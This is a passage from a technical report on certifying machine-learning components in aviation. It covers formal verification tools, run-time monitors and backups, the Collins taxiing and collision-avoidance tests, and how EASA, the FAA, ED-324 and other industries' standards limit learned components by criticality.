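A developer can run several tools and compare their answers. For ACAS Xu, the three tools that settled every question, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, all reported 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Agreement is weaker evidence if the tools could share a mistake, as with redundant channels in an aircraft. Vibecheck uses bounds in the style of α,β-CROWN, while PyRAT relies mainly on a different way of representing ranges of values, so its agreement with the other two is stronger evidence.

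A more convincing solution is for the tool to write out its proof in steps that a much smaller program can check. Engineers would then have to trust only the checker, and it would not matter whether a person or an AI had written the tool. Research on such proofs is under way, and Ladner and colleagues name them as a long-term goal for the contest. The tools are also becoming easier to obtain. According to MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, engineers have been able to run the winning tool from the company's design software since its first 2026 release. However, Schweiger and colleagues knew of no tool that was qualified to provide certification evidence.

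### Proofs about images

Better tools cannot supply the formal definitions that perception networks lack, such as a definition of a runway in terms of pixels. Khlaaf and Ryan conclude that the specifications of perception systems are "not amenable to formalisation of constraints that can be proved".

Researchers usually prove robustness instead, showing that small changes to an image don't change the answer. Khlaaf and Ryan doubt that this supports any useful safety claim, because the size of the permitted change is arbitrary and nobody can list all the images around which the answer should be stable. Their criticism is fair for a claim about the whole domain, but engineers can still use robustness proofs to find weak spots and compare two versions of a network.

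The permitted changes can be extremely small. In one set of contest questions, a camera that recognises objects in a room moves only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree, which is less than a robot's camera would move from vibration alone. The winner settled 99 of these 100 questions and proved 93 of them.

Another set of questions concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Researchers replaced the camera with a second network that generates images, so the combined network takes only four numbers as input: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two values that vary the surroundings. Nine tools answered all 60 questions about the combined network. Because it has so few inputs, the methods that work for ACAS Xu can also handle it.

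The proofs apply only to images that the generator can produce. If the generator never learned to produce images of wet taxiways or parked fuel trucks, the proofs do not cover them. Engineers would have to show that the generator covers everything the camera might capture, but they have no formal definition of that range. When they cannot show this for a critical function, they need protection from outside the model, such as a monitor with a backup.

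## Monitors and backups for complex models in critical functions

Run-time assurance lets engineers use a learned component in a critical function without showing that the component is always right. The same steps repeat throughout operation:

1. The learned component proposes an action, such as steering two degrees to the left.
2. A monitor checks the proposal, or the state of the aircraft, against a safe limit.
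3. If the check passes, a switch sends the proposal to the controls.
4. If the check fails, the switch disconnects the learned component and hands over to a backup.
5. The backup takes a simpler action that engineers have verified, such as braking to a stop.

The reference design in aviation is ASTM F3269-17, a standard for unmanned aircraft that contain "complex functions", including learned components. As Cofer explained in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), the goal was a standard that the FAA would accept as sufficient protection. Developers could then keep changing the complex function without recertifying the vehicle. This would especially help with learned components, because retraining can invalidate earlier test results.

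Redman and colleagues say that a monitor's assurance level must match the severity of a failure in the function it monitors, even if the learned component has a lower level. For a level A steering function, engineers would therefore develop the monitor, switch and backup to level A. These parts also need their own sensors, power and computing resources, so that a fault in the learned component cannot disable them. EASA and the FAA have been cautious about allowing a lower level for the learned component, even with these protections.

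### What a monitor can check

Cofer lists four places to put a monitor:

- **Inputs:** the monitor looks for conditions in which the network is known to perform poorly.
- **Internal values:** it looks for patterns of neuron activity linked to errors.
- **Outputs:** it looks for results that break a limit or contradict each other.
- **The aircraft:** it looks for danger directly, such as a position too close to the runway edge.

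Only the last of these requires no knowledge of the network. A monitor that measures the distance to the runway edge works equally well for any network, so engineers can treat the network as a black box.

Output limits are harder to choose, because a steering estimate that is wrong by a metre can be harmless in one situation and cause an accident in another. Pasareanu (2024), in *Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, describes a way to derive these limits. Engineers replace the image network with a simplified model of its possible outputs, then use a proof tool to find which outputs keep the whole system safe. The resulting conditions can serve as a monitor during operation.

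Monitoring a network's internal values is hardest. Redman and colleagues suggest it for new functions that a conventional monitor cannot supervise from outside. But engineers would first have to identify which internal values are relevant to safety, so they would again face part of the problem that made the network hard to verify.

Some designs correct the learned component's output instead of disconnecting the component. An active set invariance filter changes a command only as much as safety requires. If a network outputs a command for a ten-degree turn and the safe maximum is six, the filter reduces it to six. In *Bridging the Gap* (2023), Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues apply assurance arguments to a neural network controller with such a filter. They consider such controllers "difficult or impossible to certify" under US military airworthiness criteria because they are complex and may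 keep learning.

### Multiplying the failure rates

Suppose a learned component makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, or 10⁻⁴ per hour, and the monitor misses one error in 1,000. The rate of undetected errors is then

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

Level B requires a failure rate of no more than 10⁻⁷ per hour. Demonstrating this by testing the whole system would take 30 million failure-free hours. Demonstrating the learned component's own rate of 10⁻⁴ would take only 30,000 hours, which 100 test units running continuously could complete in less than two weeks. A monitor could therefore make it practical to verify a complex black box by statistical testing.

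But, as with redundant channels, the multiplication is valid only if the monitor's misses are independent of the component's errors. Let e be the component's error rate, m the monitor's usual miss rate, and s the share of errors whose cause also stops the monitor from working. The rate of undetected errors becomes

e × [s + (1 − s) × m]

| Share of errors with a shared cause | Undetected errors per hour |
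|---|---|
| None | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.1% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| All | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |

If the network and the monitor both use cameras, fog or low sun might make both fail. If this shared cause accounts for just 1% of the network's errors, the rate of undetected errors is 11 times what the simple multiplication suggests. Improving the monitor in other conditions hardly helps, because even if it caught all the other errors, the rate would still be 10⁻⁶.

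Engineers cannot easily measure how often the model and its monitor fail together. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than one real error in 1,000, they would have to see it catch about 3,000 in a row. At one error per 10,000 hours, that would take about 30 million hours, as long as testing the whole system directly. They could save time by planting errors, but the result would apply only to the kinds of error they had thought of planting.

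Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, similarly object to multiplying two failure rates of 10⁻⁴ to claim 10⁻⁸, because nobody can validate that the failures are independent. The argument for independence has to come mainly from the design. For example, low sun can interfere with a camera but has no effect on a satellite receiver. This difference is a good reason to expect fewer shared failures, but it does not give a value for s.

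### Keeping an aircraft on the taxiway

Collins used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform to try this architecture on a network that steers an aircraft on the ground. The network estimates the position of the centreline from camera images. According to Cofer, the safety goals were to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway and to avoid stopping on the runway unnecessarily.

Three monitors estimated how far the aircraft was from the centreline without using the network:

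| Monitor | Method | When used |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Adds up the measured velocity over time | Normally |
| Conventional computer vision | Finds the painted line by its edges and pattern | When satellite navigation is missing or less accurate |
| Inertial sensors | Add up the measured acceleration over time | When the other two are unavailable |

One program selected the monitor with the highest confidence, and another commanded the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. Collins generated both from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct.

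The team deliberately trained the network badly to create unsafe behaviour. They trained one version only on morning images and had it steer at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and had it steer at noon. In both cases, the monitors slowed or stopped the aircraft depending on its predicted distance from the centreline. Collins Aerospace presents the results as evidence that the monitoring system can keep the aircraft safe when the learned component is defective.

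Taxiing is a favourable case because the aircraft can stop and satellite navigation provides a second way to find the centreline. The protection is weaker when only the inertial sensors remain. If their acceleration reading is wrong by 0.01 metres per second squared, the position error is half a metre after ten seconds but 18 metres after a minute. The monitor might then halt a correctly positioned aircraft or fail to halt one that has strayed.

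### Two plans for avoiding another aircraft

Collins later tested the approach in flight on collision avoidance, using a test aircraft and an intruder aircraft that broadcast its position. When an alert sounded, a neural network and a conventional backup planner each produced an avoidance plan. The run-time assurance software predicted the intruder's path and the test aircraft's path under each plan, assessed whether the two aircraft would stay well clear of each other, and selected a plan.

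The scenarios Cofer lists include encounters from various directions, a moving weather cell and an "intentionally defective" network. In another scenario, the system replanned to extend the period the assessment covered. A plan can look safe for the next minute but lead to trouble later, so a monitor has to keep checking plans.

Checking a plan was easier than producing one, because the software only had to predict two paths and compare them. Checking would have been much harder if the intruder had been one of the aircraft that do not report their position.

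The two demonstrations show that engineers can build such systems and that the systems can respond to gross defects, but they are weak evidence about subtle ones. A network never trained on images with afternoon light may go wrong often and obviously, giving the monitor many chances to react. Errors will be rarer in a network that passes 30,000 hours of testing, and they might not resemble the planted ones.

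### Catching errors in time

Redman and colleagues concluded in 2020 that designs with a monitor and a backup could be adequately safe as long as the system could detect and intercept bad behaviour within an acceptable delay. That delay depends on how quickly an error becomes dangerous and how long the backup takes to work.

Suppose an aircraft is taxiing at 10 metres per second and its heading is wrong by five degrees. The monitor and brakes take one second to respond, and the aircraft then slows by 2 metres per second every second. It travels 10 metres before braking and 25 metres while braking, drifting about 3.1 metres sideways in total. The monitor must act while the wheels are still more than 3.1 metres from the edge. If detection takes two seconds longer, the aircraft drifts 4.8 metres.

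At half the speed, with the original one-second delay, the aircraft drifts only about 1 metre. The "slow" command in the Collins system therefore lets the aircraft safely go closer to the edge, and it gives the network and monitors more time to improve their estimates before the system has to order a halt.

How the monitor runs also affects the delay. Redman and colleagues describe monitors that check each step of the software before allowing the next, which reveals errors quickly but may slow the system down. Other monitors check in the background, which takes less processing power but detects errors later. A monitor can check only what has happened so far and what it can predict from that, so it cannot show, as a proof can, that the component will behave well on every input.

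### When there is no safe backup

Redman and colleagues call the choice of what to do after an alarm the "steering problem", and note that the answer is different for each application. An aircraft on a taxiway can stop, but one in flight has to keep flying. A satellite can point its antenna towards Earth and wait for instructions.

During a camera-guided approach, the backup could be a go-around, in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs away. This prevents a bad landing, but if the same fog or sensor fault affects every later attempt, the aircraft needs another way to land before its fuel runs out. Once it has touched down and slowed, going around may no longer be possible, and it needs correct steering at once.

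Perception tasks also make it difficult to design a monitor. Cofer asked whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component. They could do so for keeping to a taxiway, with help from satellite navigation. But if a conventional program could find unmarked obstacles in camera images well enough to check the network, the network might be unnecessary.

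One alternative is to run two or three networks and take a vote, but Redman and colleagues doubted that anyone could ensure the networks were independent enough.

A backup can also fail without anyone noticing, because it is rarely used. Suppose it develops hidden faults at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If engineers test it every 1,000 hours, each fault remains for 500 hours on average before they find it, so the backup is broken about 0.5% of the time. Testing it before every ten-hour flight reduces this to 0.005%.

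### The cost of false alarms

An alarm when nothing is wrong may seem harmless, but each one makes the aircraft depend on the backup. Suppose the monitor in the earlier example raises a false alarm once in 100 hours, and the backup fails on one takeover in 1,000. False alarms would then lead to failed takeovers at a rate of

10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵ per hour

That is 100 times the rate of errors the monitor misses. If a failed takeover is as dangerous as a missed error, making the monitor more sensitive could reduce safety. Handovers also carry risks. An aircraft that stops on an active runway won't leave the pavement, but it may be in the path of a landing aircraft, so Collins made avoiding unnecessary stops one of its goals.

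Using several monitors can make this worse. Redman and colleagues compare it to a cockpit in which one event sets off many alarms. One monitor might trigger a climb while another triggers a descent, so engineers have to show that simultaneous alarms cannot produce a harmful combination of responses.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If no independent sensor can check the network's output, engineers can still try to detect inputs unlike its training data. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes several methods for this and applies them to airport images, self-driving data and an underwater vehicle.

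One of these methods uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. After training on familiar images, it usually reconstructs similar ones well and unfamiliar ones badly. The size of the reconstruction error therefore serves as a strangeness score. A statistical technique called conformal prediction turns the score into an alarm:

1. Engineers set aside familiar images that the autoencoder did not learn from, and calculate a score for each.
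2. In operation, the monitor calculates the score of each new image.
3. It works out what fraction of the set-aside images were at least as strange.
4. It raises an alarm if the fraction is below a chosen threshold, such as 1%.

The threshold limits false alarms to about 1% of new images from the familiar conditions. It does not set a similar limit on misses, because an unfamiliar image may happen to be easy to reconstruct, and engineers cannot test the detector on kinds of images they did not foresee.

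Even the false alarms are hard to control. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of familiar images, a camera that takes 30 images a second would set off a false alarm about every three seconds. Lowering the rate to one in a million would space false alarms about nine hours apart, but engineers would need roughly a million set-aside images to calibrate the detector, and it would miss more unfamiliar inputs. They could instead require several flagged images in a row before an alarm, but this delays detection. Consecutive images also resemble one another, so one false flag makes another more likely.

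A network may read a runway correctly through an unusual pattern of rain and misread it in an ordinary image that the detector accepts, so detecting unfamiliar inputs is not the same as detecting errors. In the Collins taxiing system, the detector only checked whether inputs resembled the training data, so that the aircraft could resume after a temporary slowdown or halt. The other three monitors measured the danger. This limited role seems sensible because nobody can establish the detector's miss rate.

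### A level A runway system with three cameras

The FAA-sponsored study *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, July 2026) examines a hypothetical system whose monitor has no such independent measurement. The system keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown, using cameras on the nose and both wings. Each camera feeds its own unit, in which a filter rejects abnormal images and a network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading. The flight management system combines the three estimates and sends commands to the autopilot.

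The study uses an existing public network and flight-simulator images of one type of aircraft on one runway. The network's creators had reduced each image to 128 grey values so that the proof tool Marabou could analyse the network. They trained it on 179,327 images from morning, afternoon, overcast and night conditions. On separate test images, the network's average squared error was four to six times as large at night as in the other conditions. For a version trained only on afternoon images, the error was 21 times as large at night as in the afternoon.

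To argue that such a component is safe, Paul and colleagues use the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to existing standards for software that those standards do not suit. A product must have all three properties:

| Property | What it requires | How the study applies it to a network |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The specified behaviour is what people actually want | Requirements are complete, and training data suit the expected conditions |
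| Correctness | The product does what the specification says in those conditions | Engineers check the trained network, and the version on its final computer, against separate data |
| Innocuity | Anything beyond the specification has no unacceptable effect | Engineers identify every way the component could contribute to an accident and assign a safeguard to each |

For learned components, an innocuity study replaces the search for unintended functions used for conventional code. It works back from the harm the component could cause. A wrong answer to an ordinary but previously unseen image counts as a failure condition, even though such errors are normal for a network. The unit containing the network has no other information to recognise the mistake with, so a safeguard has to come later in the system.

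In the study's example of a safeguard, the flight management system must announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. Paul and colleagues chose three cameras as a simple illustration, and the rule has several gaps. If low sun or darkness shifts all three estimates in the same direction, they may still agree. Two matching wrong estimates could also prevent the alarm. The delay depends on the length of a cycle, which the requirement does not fix. Ten cycles would take one second at ten cycles a second, but ten seconds at one image a second, the rate in the training data. In ten seconds, an aircraft rolling at 30 metres per second would travel 300 metres.

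The hazard assessment rates both incorrect steering and loss of steering as catastrophic. If the alarm detects unreliable estimates and the system stops using them, it may only replace incorrect steering with loss of steering. The image filters can cause the same problem when they reject an input and leave the network without an output. A pilot might take over in the supervised version, but the autonomous version needs another source of guidance.

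The argument for innocuity also depends on finding every failure condition, and Paul and colleagues concede that it is hard to prove this has been done for systems in real environments. They list only representative failures. One of their safeguards requires training data that include all known variations capable of affecting the output, but they do not assess whether that requirement is sufficient. They also leave open how to define an abnormal image, how to test whether a dataset represents complex conditions, how to quantify a network's failure rate and how to detect its failures reliably in operation.

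These are largely the questions that make image networks hard to verify. From the structured argument, engineers can see where each answer belongs and which part of the system has to provide it. A regulator can challenge the argument on specific points, but it does not yet justify level A.

### Guarding the model or assuring it

Bloomfield and Rushby would put as little trust as possible in learned parts. Classical assurance depends on a nearly complete understanding of how critical components behave, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore surround learned parts with layers of simpler systems, some of them conventional and highly assured. They contrast this with the "trustworthy" approach, where assurance comes from the model itself through better data, testing and analysis. EASA's learning assurance largely follows the second approach.

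In a later paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe the choice as between "safe use of AI" and "safe AI". They want engineers to treat learned components in systems such as self-driving cars as "untrusted black boxes" and check them from outside. They believe attempts to make the model itself trustworthy typically provide little credible assurance.

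The taxiing demonstration supports their view. Engineers could not have proved much about the badly trained network, but they could verify the software that compared the aircraft's position with a limit. That protection would still apply after the network was retrained, while most evidence about the network would not.

Supporters of model assurance can answer that a guard is sufficient only if the component it guards is reasonably good. If the network in the earlier calculation erred once an hour instead of once in 10,000 hours, the same monitor would let through an error every 1,000 hours, and the backup would have to take over about once an hour. Engineers who rely on a guard therefore still need evidence of the network's error rate, though ordinary statistical testing may be enough.

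Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that perception is a more serious difficulty for guards. A program can easily calculate whether a car will hit an object once it has the object's location, but finding the object may require machine learning. They accept that such systems need some of both approaches. To limit the trust placed in any one network, they suggest using different kinds of learned components and dividing the operating conditions into small, well-understood parts.

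Bloomfield and Rushby also call for research on AI-based checkers that are different from the systems they monitor and "demonstrably more reliable". Such a checker might make landing by camera possible at airports without radio guidance. But the checker would itself be a network that reads images, and its developers would have to demonstrate that it is more reliable than the network it checks and that the two do not fail in the same fog.

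## Where regulators and standards draw the lines

As of December 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA has finished its rules for learned components. A company seeking approval for one can use a draft industry standard, non-binding guidance from EASA, and whatever method of compliance it can agree on with the FAA for its own product. All of these limit learned components mainly by criticality. None has a scale for complexity, so the same limits apply to a network with five numerical inputs and one that processes camera images.

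### A standard that stops at level C

The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are jointly writing the draft standard, which is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Their committee began work in 2019 and includes manufacturers, regulators and universities. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper about hardware for running networks, reports that regulators will probably recognise the standard as a means of compliance. A company that followed it would then satisfy the coming rules, as companies do today by following DO-178C for conventional software.

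In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA. It was still working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and planned a second ballot for March 2026. The target has since slipped to 31 December 2026, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, which lists the standard as a draft. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from June, also lists it for the end of the year.

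In outline, a developer using the standard would:

1. Carry out the usual functional hazard assessment. If the result is above level C, the standard does not apply.
2. Draw a boundary around the model and the data processing it needs, and treat everything inside as one unit, called a machine learning constituent.
3. Write requirements for this unit, prepare the data, and train and verify the model.
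4. Build the trained model into software and hardware under the existing standards, DO-178C and DO-254.
5. Check that the installed model still performs like the trained one.

Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers have to put the separate pieces of software or hardware together before doing the last check, because only the complete unit can be compared with the trained model.

The severity of a failure also determines which objectives developers must meet and which documents they must produce, so level D requires less work than level C. In its presentation, the committee describes the ceiling as a guard against "novelty uncertainties". These details come from the seventh draft, and the final text could differ.

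The first issue covers only frozen models trained on labelled examples. The Boeing collision-avoidance network that Liu, Cofer and Osipychev analysed would fall outside it at any level, because Boeing trained the network by reinforcement learning. The committee intends to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue.

The first issue also leaves out human factors, although the level of an advisory function often depends on what pilots do with the advice. EUROCAE plans to publish a separate report on human factors on the same date as the standard. EUROCAE's reports with supporting information and worked examples are due on 30 June 2027, so the first companies to use the standard may have to work without them for six months.

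### What EASA will accept

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, initially rules out any learned component that contains parts at level A or B, because EASA has little experience with the guidance and there is no accepted way to meet some of the hardest objectives. EASA says it will revisit the limit as experience grows.

This matches the draft standard for equipment on aircraft, but EASA is stricter for air traffic management on the ground. Ground systems have their own grades, called assurance levels (AL) and software assurance levels (SWAL), which EASA maps to the aircraft levels as follows.

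| Aircraft | Ground (AL) | Ground software (SWAL) | Draft ED-324 | EASA, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | Excluded | Excluded |
| B | 2 | – | Excluded | Excluded |
| C | 3 | 2 | Covered | Aircraft accepted, ground excluded |
| – | 4 | 3 | Covered | Accepted |
| D | 5 | 4 | Covered | Accepted |

An air traffic control tool at AL 3 could therefore meet the standard and still not be acceptable to EASA. EASA's note does not explain why its limits differ from the standard's. If EASA keeps its limits after the standard is published, the two sets will need reconciling.

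Below the ceiling, EASA scales its objectives by criticality and by AI level. At higher criticality, a developer may have to satisfy an objective with independence, meaning that someone other than the person who did the work checks it, while at lower criticality the developer may be free to skip the objective. The AI level reflects how much authority people hand over to the system. A level 1 system assists a person, a level 2 system works with a person and may act under supervision, and a level 3 system acts with little or no supervision. EASA treats the AI level as largely independent of criticality, so a system that only sharpens what a pilot sees can still be critical.

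Complexity affects how easily a developer can meet the objectives, although it is not one of the measures. For example, EASA asks developers to verify that the trained model is stable across its whole ODD, which is feasible for a network with three numerical inputs but not for an image network.

EASA accepts that developers may not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective for explainability and learning assurance. They can then manage the remaining risk with a monitor and a conventional backup, or by letting the user switch the function off. These measures cannot make up for an incomplete safety assessment or lower the component's level. A monitor may therefore help an image network gain approval at level C, but not at level A.

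### From guidance to rules

The concept paper is guidance, and EASA is turning it into rules through project RMT.0742. The project's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, tie the project to the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to meet general standards of safety and oversight. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, and describes it as a set of detailed specifications that could later extend to more areas of aviation. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that the agency also wants to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

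A second proposal would fit this general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. Bailey reported that EASA planned to issue this proposal in 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) still described it as a future step on 10 September 2026. The comment period for the first proposal had closed in March, but EASA had not yet published its responses.

On 3 June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) says the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from stated rules and facts) and level 3 systems. Its scope is much broader than that of the first issue of ED-324, which will not cover reinforcement learning or any other adaptive technique.

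In a summary for a September meeting of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) said it matches assurance effort to the safety risk and to "the degree of reliance placed on" the system. It applied the same reasoning to AI tools that engineers use in their own work. A tool may need no qualification of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but if people rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. This approach allows a tool to be treated as a black box based on what happens to its output, so it would suit a very complex tool whose results were easy to check.

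EASA can approve a product without waiting for the new rules by setting special conditions for an individual project, based on the concept paper. However, the expected date of a first approval has repeatedly moved back. Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, reported hopes that a Daedalean camera system for spotting other aircraft would be certified by early 2025. Bezzecchi and colleagues later expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, thought that a system warning of runway overruns might come first, followed by traffic detection. EASA's September 2026 summary lists guidance, research and proposed rules but no approved product. This is only weak evidence that EASA had approved none, since the summary was about policy, but it would probably have mentioned a first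 approval.

### The FAA's six characteristics

The FAA has started with individual products, using issue papers like the one for the cruise-altitude adviser, and plans to generalise later. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency sees lower-risk settings, such as experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights, as good places to gain early experience. The FAA has not published a ceiling like EASA's, but it does not have to accept a proposal.

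At meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to write requirements for each system based on these characteristics and then show that the deployed model meets those requirements. The table applies the six characteristics to the hypothetical fuel gauge with three sensors and to a camera network that finds a runway.

| Characteristic | What it covers | Fuel gauge | Runway camera |
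|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data | Compare with measured fuel levels | Compare with positions people marked on images |
| Behaviour | Outputs for inputs inside the ODD, and for inputs outside it | The ODD is three ranges, so software can check every input | Hard to tell whether an image is inside the ODD |
| Expected error | How wrong the model is likely to be in use, as a statistic | Sample realistic flights | Sample realistic approaches, in every kind of weather |
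| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is | Calculate from test results | Same method, but less certain that the tests represent service |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | Limit the slope for all inputs | Measure around selected images |
| Data completeness | Whether data cover all valid inputs | Fill a grid | No agreed method |

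An applicant can produce evidence on all six items in the FAA's list from the model's inputs and outputs and the data used to build it, without explaining what any weight does. The list is therefore compatible with treating a network as a black box, although it goes further than tests against requirements. An applicant at level D would have to consider sensitivity and data completeness, which Cofer's minimum does not clearly include.

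The list also covers complexity implicitly. Developers of the fuel gauge could give strong evidence in every row, while developers of the camera network would struggle to do so in at least three. How much that mattered would depend on the requirements the FAA agreed to, which could be looser for a less critical function.

The FAA's focus on the finished model conflicts with the draft standard, ED-324. Bezzecchi and colleagues report the agency's concern that the draft emphasises how developers build a model over how well the deployed model performs. EASA is more concerned about timing, because it wants the standard ready in time for its own rules. If the two regulators do not converge, a company may have to prepare two sets of evidence for the same network. The FAA's concern seems justified for small networks, where exhaustive tests or a proof on the deployed version could be more convincing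 than any record of careful training. No such direct evidence exists for an image network, so the argument has to rely more on the quality of the data and training.

### One ceiling for very different models

Suppose one company develops a collision-avoidance network with five numerical inputs, and another develops a network that lands an aircraft by camera. Both functions are level A, so neither company can use ED-324, and EASA will accept neither network. Yet the first company could prove properties over its network's whole input range in minutes, while the second could not prove them at all.

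There is a reasonable case for treating simple and complex models alike. Regulators have an accepted process for deciding how critical a function is, but no agreed measure of complexity, so if simple models had a higher limit, regulators would have to settle every dispute about which models are simple. Even with a proof, they would still have to judge its list of properties and the tool that produced it. The committee also had not agreed on levels A and B, and waiting for agreement would have delayed the guidance for levels C and D.

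The main objection to the ceiling is that it mostly restricts developers of small networks like those in HCAS, who may be able to produce enough evidence for level A. Developers of image networks could not produce that evidence even without the ceiling.

The ceiling can also apply to only one of two products that behave identically. If a small network's inputs are rounded to a grid, a developer could run it on every grid point, store its advice in a table and install the table in the aircraft instead. Because the aircraft would then carry no trained model, the developer could argue that the limits on learned components no longer applied. Regulators might still reasonably ask how the developer produced the table. But the table could reach level A through established methods of checking data, while the network could not. The developer would lose the memory savings that made the network attractive.

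It is unclear what experience would justify raising the ceiling, though its supporters can reply that it is temporary. Even a service record long enough to demonstrate the level C rate would fall short of the level A rate by a factor of 10,000. Service at level C can show that developers follow the process properly and that regulators can review the evidence, but it cannot demonstrate the level A rate. An argument for level A will therefore need proof or exhaustive testing, however long regulators wait.

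A ceiling on criticality makes sense for a first issue, and it is a simple way to stop weak arguments for complex models from reaching regulators who are not ready to judge them. But it also means that nobody gains experience with certifying the small, critical networks for which the strongest evidence is available. A narrow exception, using the test that DO-254 already applies to simple hardware, would let regulators start on those networks without defining complexity as a number.

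### Scales used outside civil aviation

Other industries also sort learned components before deciding what evidence to ask for, but they use different scales.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety across industries, comes closest to including complexity. It uses two scales. The first is the class of technology. In class I, engineers can develop and review the AI with existing safety standards. In class II, they cannot fully do so, but they can identify additional methods that would give enough confidence. In class III, they know of no sufficient set of methods. The second scale is the usage level. At level A, the AI is part of a safety system in operation. At level B, engineers use it only to develop such a system. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can still affect it indirectly, and at level D it is outside the function and cannot affect it.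 Neither scale measures how bad a failure would be, which engineers grade separately, for example with the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains guidance but no binding requirements. Its planned successor, TS 22440, is meant to add requirements. In June 2026, ELISA still listed TS 22440 as a draft, which included an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

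The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, dates from 2012 and applies to all kinds of software. It combines the severity of an accident with the software's degree of control to give a criticality index from 1, the strictest, to 5.

| Software control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nobody can step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: time for an independent safeguard to act | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
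| Redundant: several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: informs an operator, who need not act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, engineers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2 they no longer analyse the code, and at index 3 they no longer analyse the design either. At index 4 they do only safety testing, so they can treat the software as a black box. Index 5 requires no safety-specific work.

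Analyzing a network's code at index 1 would reveal little, but the standard sets no limit that would stop the project. If engineers leave the index 1 work incomplete, the program manager must either fund it or record a high risk and seek formal acceptance of it. A military project can therefore field a learned component that civil regulators would refuse, as long as someone with the authority to accept the risk does so.

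The military table also separates severity from the operator's role, which civil aviation combines. In aviation, a pilot's ability to catch an error can reduce the severity of a failure, and so the required assurance level. Under MIL-STD-882E, severity reflects the accident itself, and the operator's role counts toward the control category. This makes assumptions about operators easier to see, but an engineer can count the operator twice by lowering the severity because the operator will notice the error, then choosing a weaker control category for the same reason.

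The European space industry's 2024 handbook on qualifying machine learning, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, grades software by criticality, from category A for catastrophic consequences to D for minor ones. It covers categories B to D and pairs the learned component with a safety cage, which is conventional software around the model that keeps its effects within safe limits. Category B, for critical consequences, is broad because losing an uncrewed spacecraft's mission normally counts as critical rather than catastrophic.

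ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, is a specification on AI safety in road vehicles. It supplements existing standards, including ISO 26262, which sets an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers derive the level from how severe the injuries could be, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how well the driver or others could avoid the harm. ISO/PAS 8800 adds work on data, training and the safety argument, and has no ceiling like the one in aviation.

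| Scheme | First scale | Second scale | Limit for learned components |
|---|---|---|---|
| ED-324/ARP6983 (draft) | Severity of failure, as level A to E | None | Level C |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Severity of failure, as level A to E | Authority given to the AI | Level C in aircraft, one grade lower on the ground |
| FAA issue papers | Severity of failure, as level A to E | None; six characteristics to evidence | Case by case, starting low |
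| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Whether known methods can assure the technology | The AI's role in the safety function | No known route for class III in a safety function |
| MIL-STD-882E | Severity of accident | Degree of software control | None; missing work becomes a risk to accept |
| ECSS-E-HB-40-02A | Severity of failure, as category A to D | None | Category B, with a safety cage |
| ISO/PAS 8800 with ISO 26262 | Severity, exposure and controllability, as ASIL A to D | None | None |

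### The same braking function in each scheme

An aircraft on a taxiway, a military truck, a planetary rover and a car could all use the same network, one that looks for obstacles in camera images and stops the vehicle when it finds one.

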